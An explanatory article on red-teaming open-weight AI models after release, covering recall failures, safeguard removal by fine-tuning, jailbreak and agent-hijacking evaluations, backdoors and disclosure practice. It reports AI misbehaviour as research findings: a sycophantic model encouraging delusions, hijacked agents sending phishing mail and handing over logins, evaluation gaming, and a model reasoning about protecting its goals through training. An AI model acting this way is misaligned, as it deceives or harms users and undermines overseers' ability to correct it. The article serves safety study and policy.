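# Outside red-teaming of open-weight AI models: testing before release and after it

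## What can still be done about a model after its weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify. People download its weights, which are the numbers that the developer sets during training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stays on its provider's servers. Users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other software send it requests, and the provider can change it for all users at once.

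These two labels simplify a longer scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, ranging from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training code and data are all freely available. Most models called "open source" fall short of the last level because their developers publish the weights but not the code and data.

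Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail or cause harm to find its flaws. A flaw is any behaviour that breaks the model's stated or expected limits, including security holes, flattery, bad medical advice and willing help with a crime. Developers red-team their own models and also draw on outside testers, who are people or organisations they do not employ, from government institutes to hobbyists. Much of the work is looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

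Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and every copy includes the results of that training. Other safeguards are external, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Whoever runs the model can switch these off, so the provider controls them on a hosted model, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them.

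When an outside red-teamer reports a flaw in a hosted model, the provider can repair the model, and every user automatically gets the repaired version. Whether red-teaming is as useful for an open-weight model depends on what a finding can still change once other people have copies.

### The same flaw in a hosted and an open-weight model

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), widespread reports described the model supporting outright delusions.

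OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's own checks. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some in-house testers had remarked that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions a provider places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and they got the older model back without having to do anything.

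In August of the same year, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its largest open-weight model at the time. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI could reverse the first release but could not have reversed this one, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights. If outsiders had found the same sycophancy in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have trained it out and published new weights, but the old weights would have kept running wherever somebody had installed them. The Sunday-night change to the system prompt would only have been advice, because each operator sets the system prompt on their own copy.

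A developer can still publish a new version, add-on or filter to fix an open-weight model, but the fix protects only those who choose to install it. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", and that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

This has a benefit, as the GPT-4o episode shows. OpenAI imposed the bad update as easily as the later fix, whereas the operator of an open-weight model can decline an update and keep a version that works. A provider also cannot shut down a downloaded copy, whether flawed or sound, which matters especially to scientists. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) examined 20,575 papers that used closed models from major providers and found that 34.3% relied on at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026.

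No one knows how many copies of gpt-oss-120b a fix would have to reach. Three million downloads a month indicate great interest, but download figures don't measure how many copies are in use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 open language models, explains why. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download, so bots and automated software tests inflate the total. But a company that downloads the weights once and runs them across its whole infrastructure may count as a single download.

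### Who installs a corrected version

The most direct remedy is to release a corrected version of the model. This reaches operators who follow the developer's announcements and have time to test a replacement, but not those who built something on the original model and stopped following updates. No study appears to have measured how long a superseded open-weight model stays in use after its developer publishes a fix, so evidence on the size of this second group has to come from related questions.

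*When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined how often software projects change the AI models they use. It compared 2,814 pairs of consecutive releases from 310 open-source projects on GitHub that use downloadable models. The models changed in 14.4% of the pairs, while ordinary software libraries changed in 38.1%. Of the model changes, 89% were additions and 3% were replacements. Of 451 release lines (a project can maintain more than one), 23, or 5.1%, ever swapped one model for another.

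That looks bad for opt-in fixes, though 5.1% is not an estimate of the share of users who would install one. The projects use all kinds of downloadable models, including small language-processing components that are nothing like a chatbot. Safety is not among the five main groups of reasons that developers recorded for changing a model, so the figures mostly describe what developers do when nobody has warned them of a problem. A warning about a serious flaw might well produce a faster response. Banyongrakkul and colleagues also counted version updates only for libraries, so they would miss a case where the model's developer overwrites the files under the old name and the user's software fetches the new ones automatically. Still, developers routinely update libraries, and nothing in these histories suggests that they now do the same for models.

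People who rent access to a model evidently move on quickly, while people who build on its weights seem to move more slowly. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies, gave Lambert and Brand a monthly list of its ten most-used open models. Meta's share of the traffic to those ten models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, as no Llama model was left in the top ten. Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of the new modified models appearing on Hugging Face, although both had seen few new releases over the previous year.

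Older model families remain in heavy use among people who run models on their own machines, even after successors arrive. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys searched the internet for exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for this purpose, and found 175,000, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. *Silent Brothers*, SentinelOne's account of the study, ranks Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 as the top three model families however the data are weighted. Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, came behind all three in the ranking that SecurityWeek reported. Because these families are broad, the ranking cannot show whether any given server was running a version with a known flaw that has since been corrected.

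A more basic difficulty is telling people that an urgent fix exists, because the developer would have no address to send it to. In the same study, SentinelOne could not identify the operators of nearly a fifth of the servers, and SecurityWeek puts the share on fixed-access telecom networks, including home connections, at 56%.

### Whether derivatives inherit the fix

A derivative is a modified copy of an open-weight model, often republished by someone other than the developer. Most derivatives come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes or text in a minority language. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its vulnerabilities.

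Fixes are harder to pass on to derivative models. When the original developer publishes corrected weights, derivatives of the old ones do not change. The maker of each derivative would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version and publish the result, and its users would then have to switch. Any of these people may have lost interest long ago. There seem to be no data on how often a fix reaches a derivative's users.

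*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) examined whether public derivatives of two small models were as safe as their parents, using standard tests of whether a model goes along with harmful requests. In the Llama group, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the parent's. That average includes the raw version from before Meta's instruction training, which is not really a derivative and scored worst. Without it, the average drop among the remaining seven is about 3.1 points. One derivative was 14 points less safe than its parent, and another was 6 points safer. The Qwen group showed no average drop. The sample is small, favours models with good documentation, and includes some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. Still, the results suggest that a safety test of the parent is a poor guide to any particular derivative. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*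 (2026) makes the same point about derivatives in general, and adds that no mechanism exists for testing them before people use them.

Han and Takahashi also built a partial remedy. Their patch is a small add-on to the weights that they compute once from the parent model and can then attach to any of its derivatives without further training. On the Llama derivatives, it raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than the derivatives had lost. But it recovered only 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost in the overall average, which also covers help with cyberattacks, needless refusals and general ability. On the Qwen derivatives, the trade-off between safety and usefulness was sharper. Making one patch for a whole family is less work than retraining each member. But somebody must still attach it to each derivative and can detach it just as easily, and the researchers do not claim that it withstands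 a determined attacker.

A companion filter avoids some of this trouble because it sits outside the model, so the operator need not replace anything. A company that runs a customer-service assistant on an older Llama derivative could add a new filter without changing the weights. Such a company is the typical beneficiary because it wants the protection and has staff to install it. Casper and colleagues call such tools very valuable to release alongside open weights, but trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. A hobbyist who never hears of the filter will not benefit from it, and someone who wants harmful output will leave it off.

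### Delisting, and the recall of WizardLM-2

A developer can also try to withdraw the model by deleting the weights from its own page, and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove other people's copies. Bengio and colleagues consider removal by a platform a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but no barrier to a motivated person if someone has saved the model or posted it elsewhere.

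On 15 April 2024, a Microsoft research team called WizardLM published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, with two of its three sizes available for download. The weights were taken down within hours. The team apologised on Hugging Face, saying it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required step in the release process, and would complete the test and publish the models again as soon as possible. No official re-release appears to have followed. According to a report from The Information, excerpted by Slashdot, the team had broken a rule that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve any model before publication, after tests of whether it can carry out harmful tasks such as producing violent content.

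404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* found that several people had downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face. The team had published both available sizes under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone pass copies on. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B 4bit* page also offers a compressed version that a user made from their own upload of the model. One re-upload of the larger model, at Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still drawing 9,808 downloads a month in 2026, some two years after the withdrawal. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, so it is unclear whether the company ever asked the platforms to remove these copies. Without such removals, casual users never faced the obstacle that delisting can create. Even if a government had the power to order a model recalled, the order would reach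 only the copies that someone could find.

The recall could also have worked through companies that host open-weight models for paying customers. Such a company has roughly the control that OpenAI had over GPT-4o. It can swap the version, add a filter or drop the model, and the change reaches all its customers. This is probably the most effective option left after release, because one decision covers many users, even if they don't know about the flaw. But it doesn't help people who run the weights themselves, and each company decides on its own whether to act.

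OctoAI, one such company, had put WizardLM-2 online shortly before Microsoft withdrew it. It kept the model up with an "experimental" label and, within days, had the testing firm Vijil run a version of the toxicity test that had been skipped. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* reports an average pass rate of 98.33% across nine categories, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model that Microsoft's team had built on. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and the test was no substitute for Microsoft's review because only 50 of the 9,900 prompts were adversarial attacks. The model failed two of those 50. In 2026 OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still offered the model for sale and ranked it 240th in weekly use.

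Nobody seems to have shown that WizardLM-2 did any harm, and by OctoAI's figures it may have been less toxic than the model it came from. The case is still a fair test of recall, and if anything the conditions favored success. One of the world's largest software companies failed to recall the model even though it acted within hours, before most potential users had heard of it.

### Users who do not want the fix

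The users discussed so far miss a fix mostly because they don't notice it or can't be reached. Others avoid the fix because they want the flaw. Safeguards built into the model come with every copy, so they can still restrain these users, but only if the safeguards hold.

A model's trained refusals hold up poorly once its weights are public. Safety training adjusts the same weights that store everything else the model has learned, so that a harmful request tends to produce a refusal, and the owner has no separate refusal component to lock. Most of the underlying knowledge remains, and further training can reverse the adjustment. This can happen by accident, when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless examples and weakens some of its refusals. The provider of a hosted model controls whether and how customers may fine-tune it. Attacks through fine-tuning still occur, but according to *A Multi-Tiered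 AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* the provider can detect them and revoke the resulting model. Nobody can do either when the weights are open.

Researchers have measured how much further training it takes to remove a model's safeguards. They usually count steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of examples. Training a large model from scratch takes a great many steps. Casper and colleagues, reviewing these experiments, report that leading methods for safety training and for making a model forget dangerous material have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but when other teams attack the same defences, the best last around several hundred steps. One step can cover several examples, so the gap between these results is smaller than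 it looks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts the cost of removing safety training at a few hundred dollars, while Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At either price, cost alone will deter few people.

Protection lasts longer if the developer leaves dangerous material out of the original training data, because the model never learns it and an attacker has to teach it from nothing. Bengio and colleagues cite a result in which this filtering resisted hostile fine-tuning ten times better than defences added after training. Filtering has worked best for whole technical fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, and less well for general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge could still answer questions about biological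 threats when given a suitable textbook or paper. A developer can also filter the data only before training. If an outside tester finds dangerous knowledge in a published model, the developer can leave the material out of the next one, but the copies already in circulation will still contain it.

Releasing a corrected version with firmer refusals does little to stop someone who intends to misuse the model. That person can remove the refusals from the new weights about as easily as from the old ones, or keep using the old ones.

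## Which findings are still useful after release?

A finding about a public model is useful only if someone can still act on it, and that person is often not the developer. Findings fall into four classes by who can act on them. A jailbreak mostly interests people who want the model to misbehave, and anyone with the weights has other ways to make it do so. A dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, matters to the people who would have to defend against it. Other flaws harm well-meaning users, and whoever deploys the model can often work around them. When many models share a flaw, the people who train the next one can try to avoid it.

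### Jailbreaks

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

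The gap is striking, but it matters much less for attackers who run the model themselves. They don't need the jailbreak to get past R1-0528's refusals because they can train the refusals away, and they could do the same to an open-weight model that scored 8%.

A high refusal score doesn't measure what someone could do with an open-weight model after removing its refusal training. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of the requests with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten other tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI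 describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because the testers used only prompts and left the refusal training in place.

Jailbreak findings remain more useful when the attacker does not control the copy of the model. If a shop builds its customer-service assistant on R1-0528, a customer who wants something illegal from it can only send it messages, so he needs a jailbreak. The shop wants the safeguards to hold, and it can use CAISI's results to decide whether to add a filter or choose another model. A company that hosts R1-0528 for paying customers can do the same.

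Jailbreak findings are also of some use after release because the best models are so large. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, point out that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. An attacker who has neither would have to use a copy hosted by a company, which can respond to a reported jailbreak. Tse and colleagues also warn that someone better equipped could strip the safeguards and republish the model, which would end this advantage. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, cite analyses that found numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to switch off safeguards.

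### Dangerous capabilities

Defenders can use a finding about what a model can do without changing any copy of the model. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published such a finding about hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with hosted ones, which the institute calls closed, and examines how long an open-weight model takes to match the best closed models after they appear.

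The institute gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography, with five attempts at each. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. The hardest eight required an expert with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

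Short tasks test whether a model has particular skills, but not whether it can combine them. So the institute also tested the models in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability.

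The institute estimated from these results that the gap was four to seven months. It had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

For a bank or a software company, that gap is a rough deadline for finding holes in its own systems. It can use the best closed models to look for them now, and should expect attackers to have similar help within months, with no provider watching what they do. Cost will not delay many attackers. At advertised prices, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark argues more broadly that most AI policy is based on the assumption that a small number of companies can screen users and block requests, which no longer holds once powerful models are public. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed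 models, but UK AISI makes much the same point about safeguards that depend on control over access.

The deadline figure for short tasks has some independent support, since CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, using a partly different set of tests. The figure for the simulated network is weaker because UK AISI ran fewer tests of that kind, and the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had seen. UK AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

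Such findings also go out of date quickly. By late July a newer Chinese model had overtaken GLM-5.2, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

A capability finding must be specific to help a defender. CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions is less helpful than the hacking tests because it scored the model's willingness to answer and the detail of its answers, but not their accuracy. GLM-5.2 answered more questions than the American models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. A health ministry could not tell from these results whether the answers would bring anyone closer to a weapon, so it would not know what to prepare for.

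### Flaws that hurt well-meaning users

Many people now use models as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a web browser. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write. CAISI describes agent hijacking as an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email, a website or a code repository, hoping the agent will follow them instead of doing the user's task.

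In CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the leading American models. Agents that followed them sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over users' login details, all in a simulated environment.

Unlike the criminal with his own copy of R1-0528, the hijacker only writes the email. Somebody else runs the model, so the hijacker cannot strip out its safeguards, and the person who can has good reason to keep them. The finding therefore remains useful for as long as anyone uses the model. A company that learns of it can give the agent fewer permissions, require a person to approve outgoing messages, or switch to a model that resists better. Public weights do help the hijacker by letting him download the same model and practise on it unobserved. Testers can do the same,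 which Tse and colleagues count among the benefits of openness because it makes red-teaming more realistic.

A company that wants to switch models needs to know which ones better resist hijacking, and outside testers may be the only people who have checked. Z.ai published no results on agent security for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested the model in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. Its testers started with 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious goals. For each goal and type of file, they used the attack that had worked best on a separate set of practice cases. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an automated system that repeatedly invented attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The second result is only a rough guide because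 it covers one malicious goal and one type of file.

No current model removes the problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' figures for major models released up to July 2025 show that attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. Limiting permissions and requiring human approval are therefore likely to protect a company more than a better model alone.

Other flaws in this class don't involve attackers. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) mentions speech-to-text tools that doctors use to write up consultations. Researchers found that these tools had put invented material into patients' records, including violent language and treatments that never took place. A hospital that knows this can keep the recordings and have clinicians check the notes. Similarly, if gpt-oss had the flattery problem that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, a mental-health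 charity using gpt-oss could rewrite the system prompt or decide that the model was unsuitable for people in distress.

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, often a particular phrase, that makes an otherwise normal model behave as an attacker chose. Bengio and colleagues report research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one. If a tester finds the trigger and publishes it, anyone who runs the model can block it. But a model with a backdoor can behave normally in every test that leaves out the trigger, so finding no backdoor is weak evidence that there is none.

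Insecure code is an easier case for a deployer. If testers find that a model tends to write code with security holes, a software company can check the model's code with the same reviews and scanners it uses for human programmers. The company does not need the developer to help, or even to agree that there is a problem.

CAISI also found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. A newspaper or a school might want to know that, but it might also want a second opinion, because CAISI's mandate is partly political. The announcement describes the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and because the weights are public, a sceptic can download the same models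 and test them.

### Flaws that many models share

A finding that applies to models in general can improve the next ones, whoever makes them.

The most direct way to use findings after release is adversarial training, in which a developer trains the next model to resist attacks that have worked. Successful attacks are plentiful, and Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced study that collected more than 60,000. The effect has been modest so far, since the attack success rates that developers report have fallen only slightly over time.

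Some findings reveal a flaw in a training method, which helps developers decide whether to use it again. Discovering that a model can easily relearn dangerous material it was trained to forget doesn't fix that model, but a developer planning a new one can filter its training data instead. Bengio and colleagues also describe research in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code unexpectedly gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for a narrow purpose can now check whether its behaviour has changed in other areas.

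In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research published a finding that only people who train models can act on. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo worries that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. Z.ai and other developers can look for such reasoning when they train their next models. The finding will be much less useful if the behaviour is peculiar to GLM-5.3, which can't be determined from one model.

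Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open-weight models, a single flaw can cause failures in all of them at once. This also makes a finding about a popular base model more valuable, because the makers of every product built on that model can learn about the flaw from it.

### What testers can do with the weights

Outsiders can test hosted models too, through an API. The weights let them do four further things.

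Outside testers who have a model's weights can record or change the intermediate results of the calculations that turn its input into an output. UK AISI says that some of its safety research requires this access. gentic.news describes one example, which concerns evaluation gaming, where a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic had studied this in its own models by "steering", which means altering a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. A UK AISI team tried the same kind of experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model. The team concluded that Anthropic had probably found real gaming, but that people should treat safety claims based on steering with caution until researchers better understand how steering in unrelated directions affects a model. Outsiders could not have run that check on Claude unless Anthropic had given them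 access.

Testers benefit from seeing more than a model's final text, even if they don't study its inner workings. François and colleagues note that some standard measures of accuracy require the probabilities behind the model's answers, which several commercial APIs do not provide.

Outside testers can also fine-tune the model. Researchers have used fine-tuning to learn how quickly safeguards can be removed and how training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on tasks unrelated to coding. A tester who wants to know what a malicious person could turn a model into needs to train it on data that the provider of a hosted model would reject.

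Testers who have their own copy of a model can repeat a test knowing that the model has not changed. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers, and checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores. It had also run DeepSeek's weights itself for the 2025 evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Other researchers can download the same files and look for mistakes, but they cannot exactly repeat the hijacking test, which CAISI keeps private.

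A fixed copy may not be the model that most people use. CAISI cautions that tests through Z.ai's own API could give different results, especially for safeguards. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested both the developer's hosted version with its filter on and a copy of the public weights without the filter. However, the hosted version also had step-by-step reasoning switched on and the other did not, so any difference between their results could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

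Finally, testers can work without permission. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's approval for its evaluation, and DeepSeek could not have closed CAISI's account halfway through. This independence matters most when the tester and the developer have reason to distrust each other, as a US agency and a Chinese company do. It also matters to students and small research groups who have no contacts at a large AI company and want to publish unfavorable results about its product.

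Testers cannot tell from the weights how people are using the model. The provider of a hosted model can search its records for signs that criminals have discovered a flaw, but Tse and colleagues point out that the developer cannot do this for copies that people run themselves. Testers may therefore find a flaw without knowing whether anyone has exploited it.

### The argument from wider scrutiny

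Some people argue from these advantages that open-weight models are safer in the long run than closed ones, because more people can examine them with better tools and should therefore find more flaws.

François and colleagues set out this view after a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. Mozilla and Columbia University hosted and paid for the meeting. A year earlier, they had coordinated an open letter, with more than 1,800 signatures, that called openness "an antidote not a poison". The contributors included people at Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open-weight models, as well as people at Google DeepMind and several universities.

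Their case rests on the variety of testers as well as the number. They expect a more varied group to notice harms that a single company would overlook, for example in languages or cultures its staff do not know. They also think safety depends on the whole system in which a model runs as much as on the model, so the developer does not have to make every repair. Whoever builds a product can add filters and other protections suited to it. They compare this with computer security, where, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, most specialists think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers.

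Flaws in an open-weight model are harder to fix than bugs in open-source software. Someone who finds a software bug can often point to the faulty line and write a better one, which users then get through a routine update. Someone who finds that R1-0528 can be jailbroken can describe the behaviour, but there is no faulty line to replace. Removing the behaviour takes further training, which may introduce new problems, and users get the fix only if they choose to switch to the retrained model. Tse and colleagues concede this, although they list independent scrutiny first among the benefits of open weights.

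François and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that a deployer can protect a product without waiting for new weights. This helps against hijacking and invented medical notes, which the deployer wants to prevent, but not against misuse, where the deployer does not want the protection. The comparison with security tools has a similar limit. Defenders can use a published security tool immediately, but the defender of an open-weight model can do little about a published jailbreak because other people have their own copies of the model.

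Even deployers who want to fix problems may struggle to do so. François and colleagues describe safety tools that duplicate one another or do not work together. They point out that most hosted models come with some filters, while developers who use open-weight models have to assemble their own. The gaps they list also include limited defences against hijacking and a shortage of tests in languages other than English. So fixing a model often falls to people with less money and expertise than the company that trained it.

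In CAISI's hijacking tests, GLM-5.2 did best among the open-weight models but still did worse than the American closed ones. If scrutiny alone made models safer, open-weight models should be pulling ahead by now. The comparison isn't a fair test of that argument, because the companies behind the closed models may have spent more on security. But it suggests that what a developer does with findings matters more than how many people can make them.

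### What findings have changed

It is hard to find a case where an outside finding about a public model clearly led to a better successor, a safer deployment or a different purchase, though several cases come close.

On 8 July 2026, CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 would help to build exploits without refusing. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back its weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The timing suggests that CAISI's finding may have influenced the delay, but Z.ai attributed it to the new model's own skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, which the company could have discovered without CAISI.

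GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking may be another example of an outside finding influencing a later model, but the order of events can't establish that without an account from inside Z.ai, the company that made it. CAISI showed in September 2025 how easily attackers could hijack agents built on models from DeepSeek, a rival Chinese company. Nine months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which no public attack in CAISI's tests could hijack. Z.ai may have read the DeepSeek evaluation and trained against such attacks. It may equally have been working on the problem already, since hijacking was well known by then.

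Developers test new models against old ones, so a lesson from one release could reach the next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of six open models, compares the new models with their predecessor, K2-V2, on the same 88 safety tasks, with 16,458 scored answers for each model. It also includes results on these tasks for Kimi K3 and one of DeepSeek's V4 models. A further 311 tasks test the new models as agents, including against hidden hostile instructions. The developers ran the comparison themselves. It can show whether a family of models is improving, but not whether an outsider's report was the cause.

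UK AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences. The institute's comparison of open and closed models makes that advice more urgent.

Purchasing is the clearest way for a finding to affect a decision. CAISI has signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, to support the evaluation of models for USAi. Federal agencies can adopt AI through this platform. The agreement gives the people who choose models a reason to read the test results, though it does not show that a finding has changed a purchase.

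Buyers who have not yet chosen a model can make full use of a finding like CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, however many copies of the weights are already in circulation. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks, chosen before it saw any results, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points (74% to 79%) on a public software engineering test, but by 16 points (44% to 60%) on a private one that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. An agency that relied on DeepSeek's figures might have chosen the wrong model for its programmers.

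## How does coordinated disclosure work when no one can push a fix?

An outside tester who finds a serious flaw in an open-weight model has to decide whom to tell first and when to tell everyone else. The standard procedure for ordinary software is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a security flaw privately to whoever can fix it, allows time for the repair, and then publishes. This works well when a fix reaches most users quickly. A fix to an open-weight model may never reach most of the model's users, so some of the steps lose their purpose.

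### The procedure in software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. Its guide, *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, sets out the steps. Someone who finds a vulnerability reports it to the vendor, which is whoever makes the software. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the problem affects several vendors, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The recipient triages the report by checking that the problem is real and deciding how urgent it is. The vendor then prepares and tests a remedy, ideally a patch that replaces the faulty code. The vendor and the finder publish the vulnerability together with the remedy, and the people who run the software, whom CERT/CC calls deployers, install the remedy.

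Everyone involved keeps the vulnerability secret until publication. This period is called the embargo, and 90 days is a common length. In an example from *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. An embargo can also end early. CERT/CC warns that leaks become more likely as more people learn the secret and as time passes, and that someone else may find the same vulnerability. It considers evidence of attacks a strong reason to publish sooner.

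Discovering, reporting and triaging a vulnerability do not depend on a patch, but the embargo does, because it is meant to give defenders something to install on the day attackers learn of the vulnerability. CERT/CC notes that if people hear of a problem without a specific remedy, attackers can have the advantage until one arrives. Deployers must then install the patch before it protects anyone.

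How quickly a fix reaches users varies by product. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), online services can usually patch most customers quickly, while traditional software takes longer because customers have to install the update. For some internet-connected devices, the owner may have to replace the hardware. Open-weight models are closest to those devices, because somebody has to act on each copy.

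CERT/CC has also dealt with an AI problem that no vendor could fix. It published a notice that machine-learning systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method, can misclassify inputs that someone has deliberately altered. The method's inventors could not repair other people's products, and there was no list of the companies that used it. CERT/CC concluded that the vendor may not be the right party to fix some AI flaws.

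Deployers can still benefit from advice when there is no patch. In 2004 CERT/CC responded to a vulnerability in the most popular web browser by suggesting that people use a different one, which was controversial at the time. Similarly, the most practical advice for someone running a flawed open-weight model is often to use a different model. That is easier to follow than "use a different bank", which CERT/CC gives as an example of advice that would alarm people today.

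### What counts as a flaw

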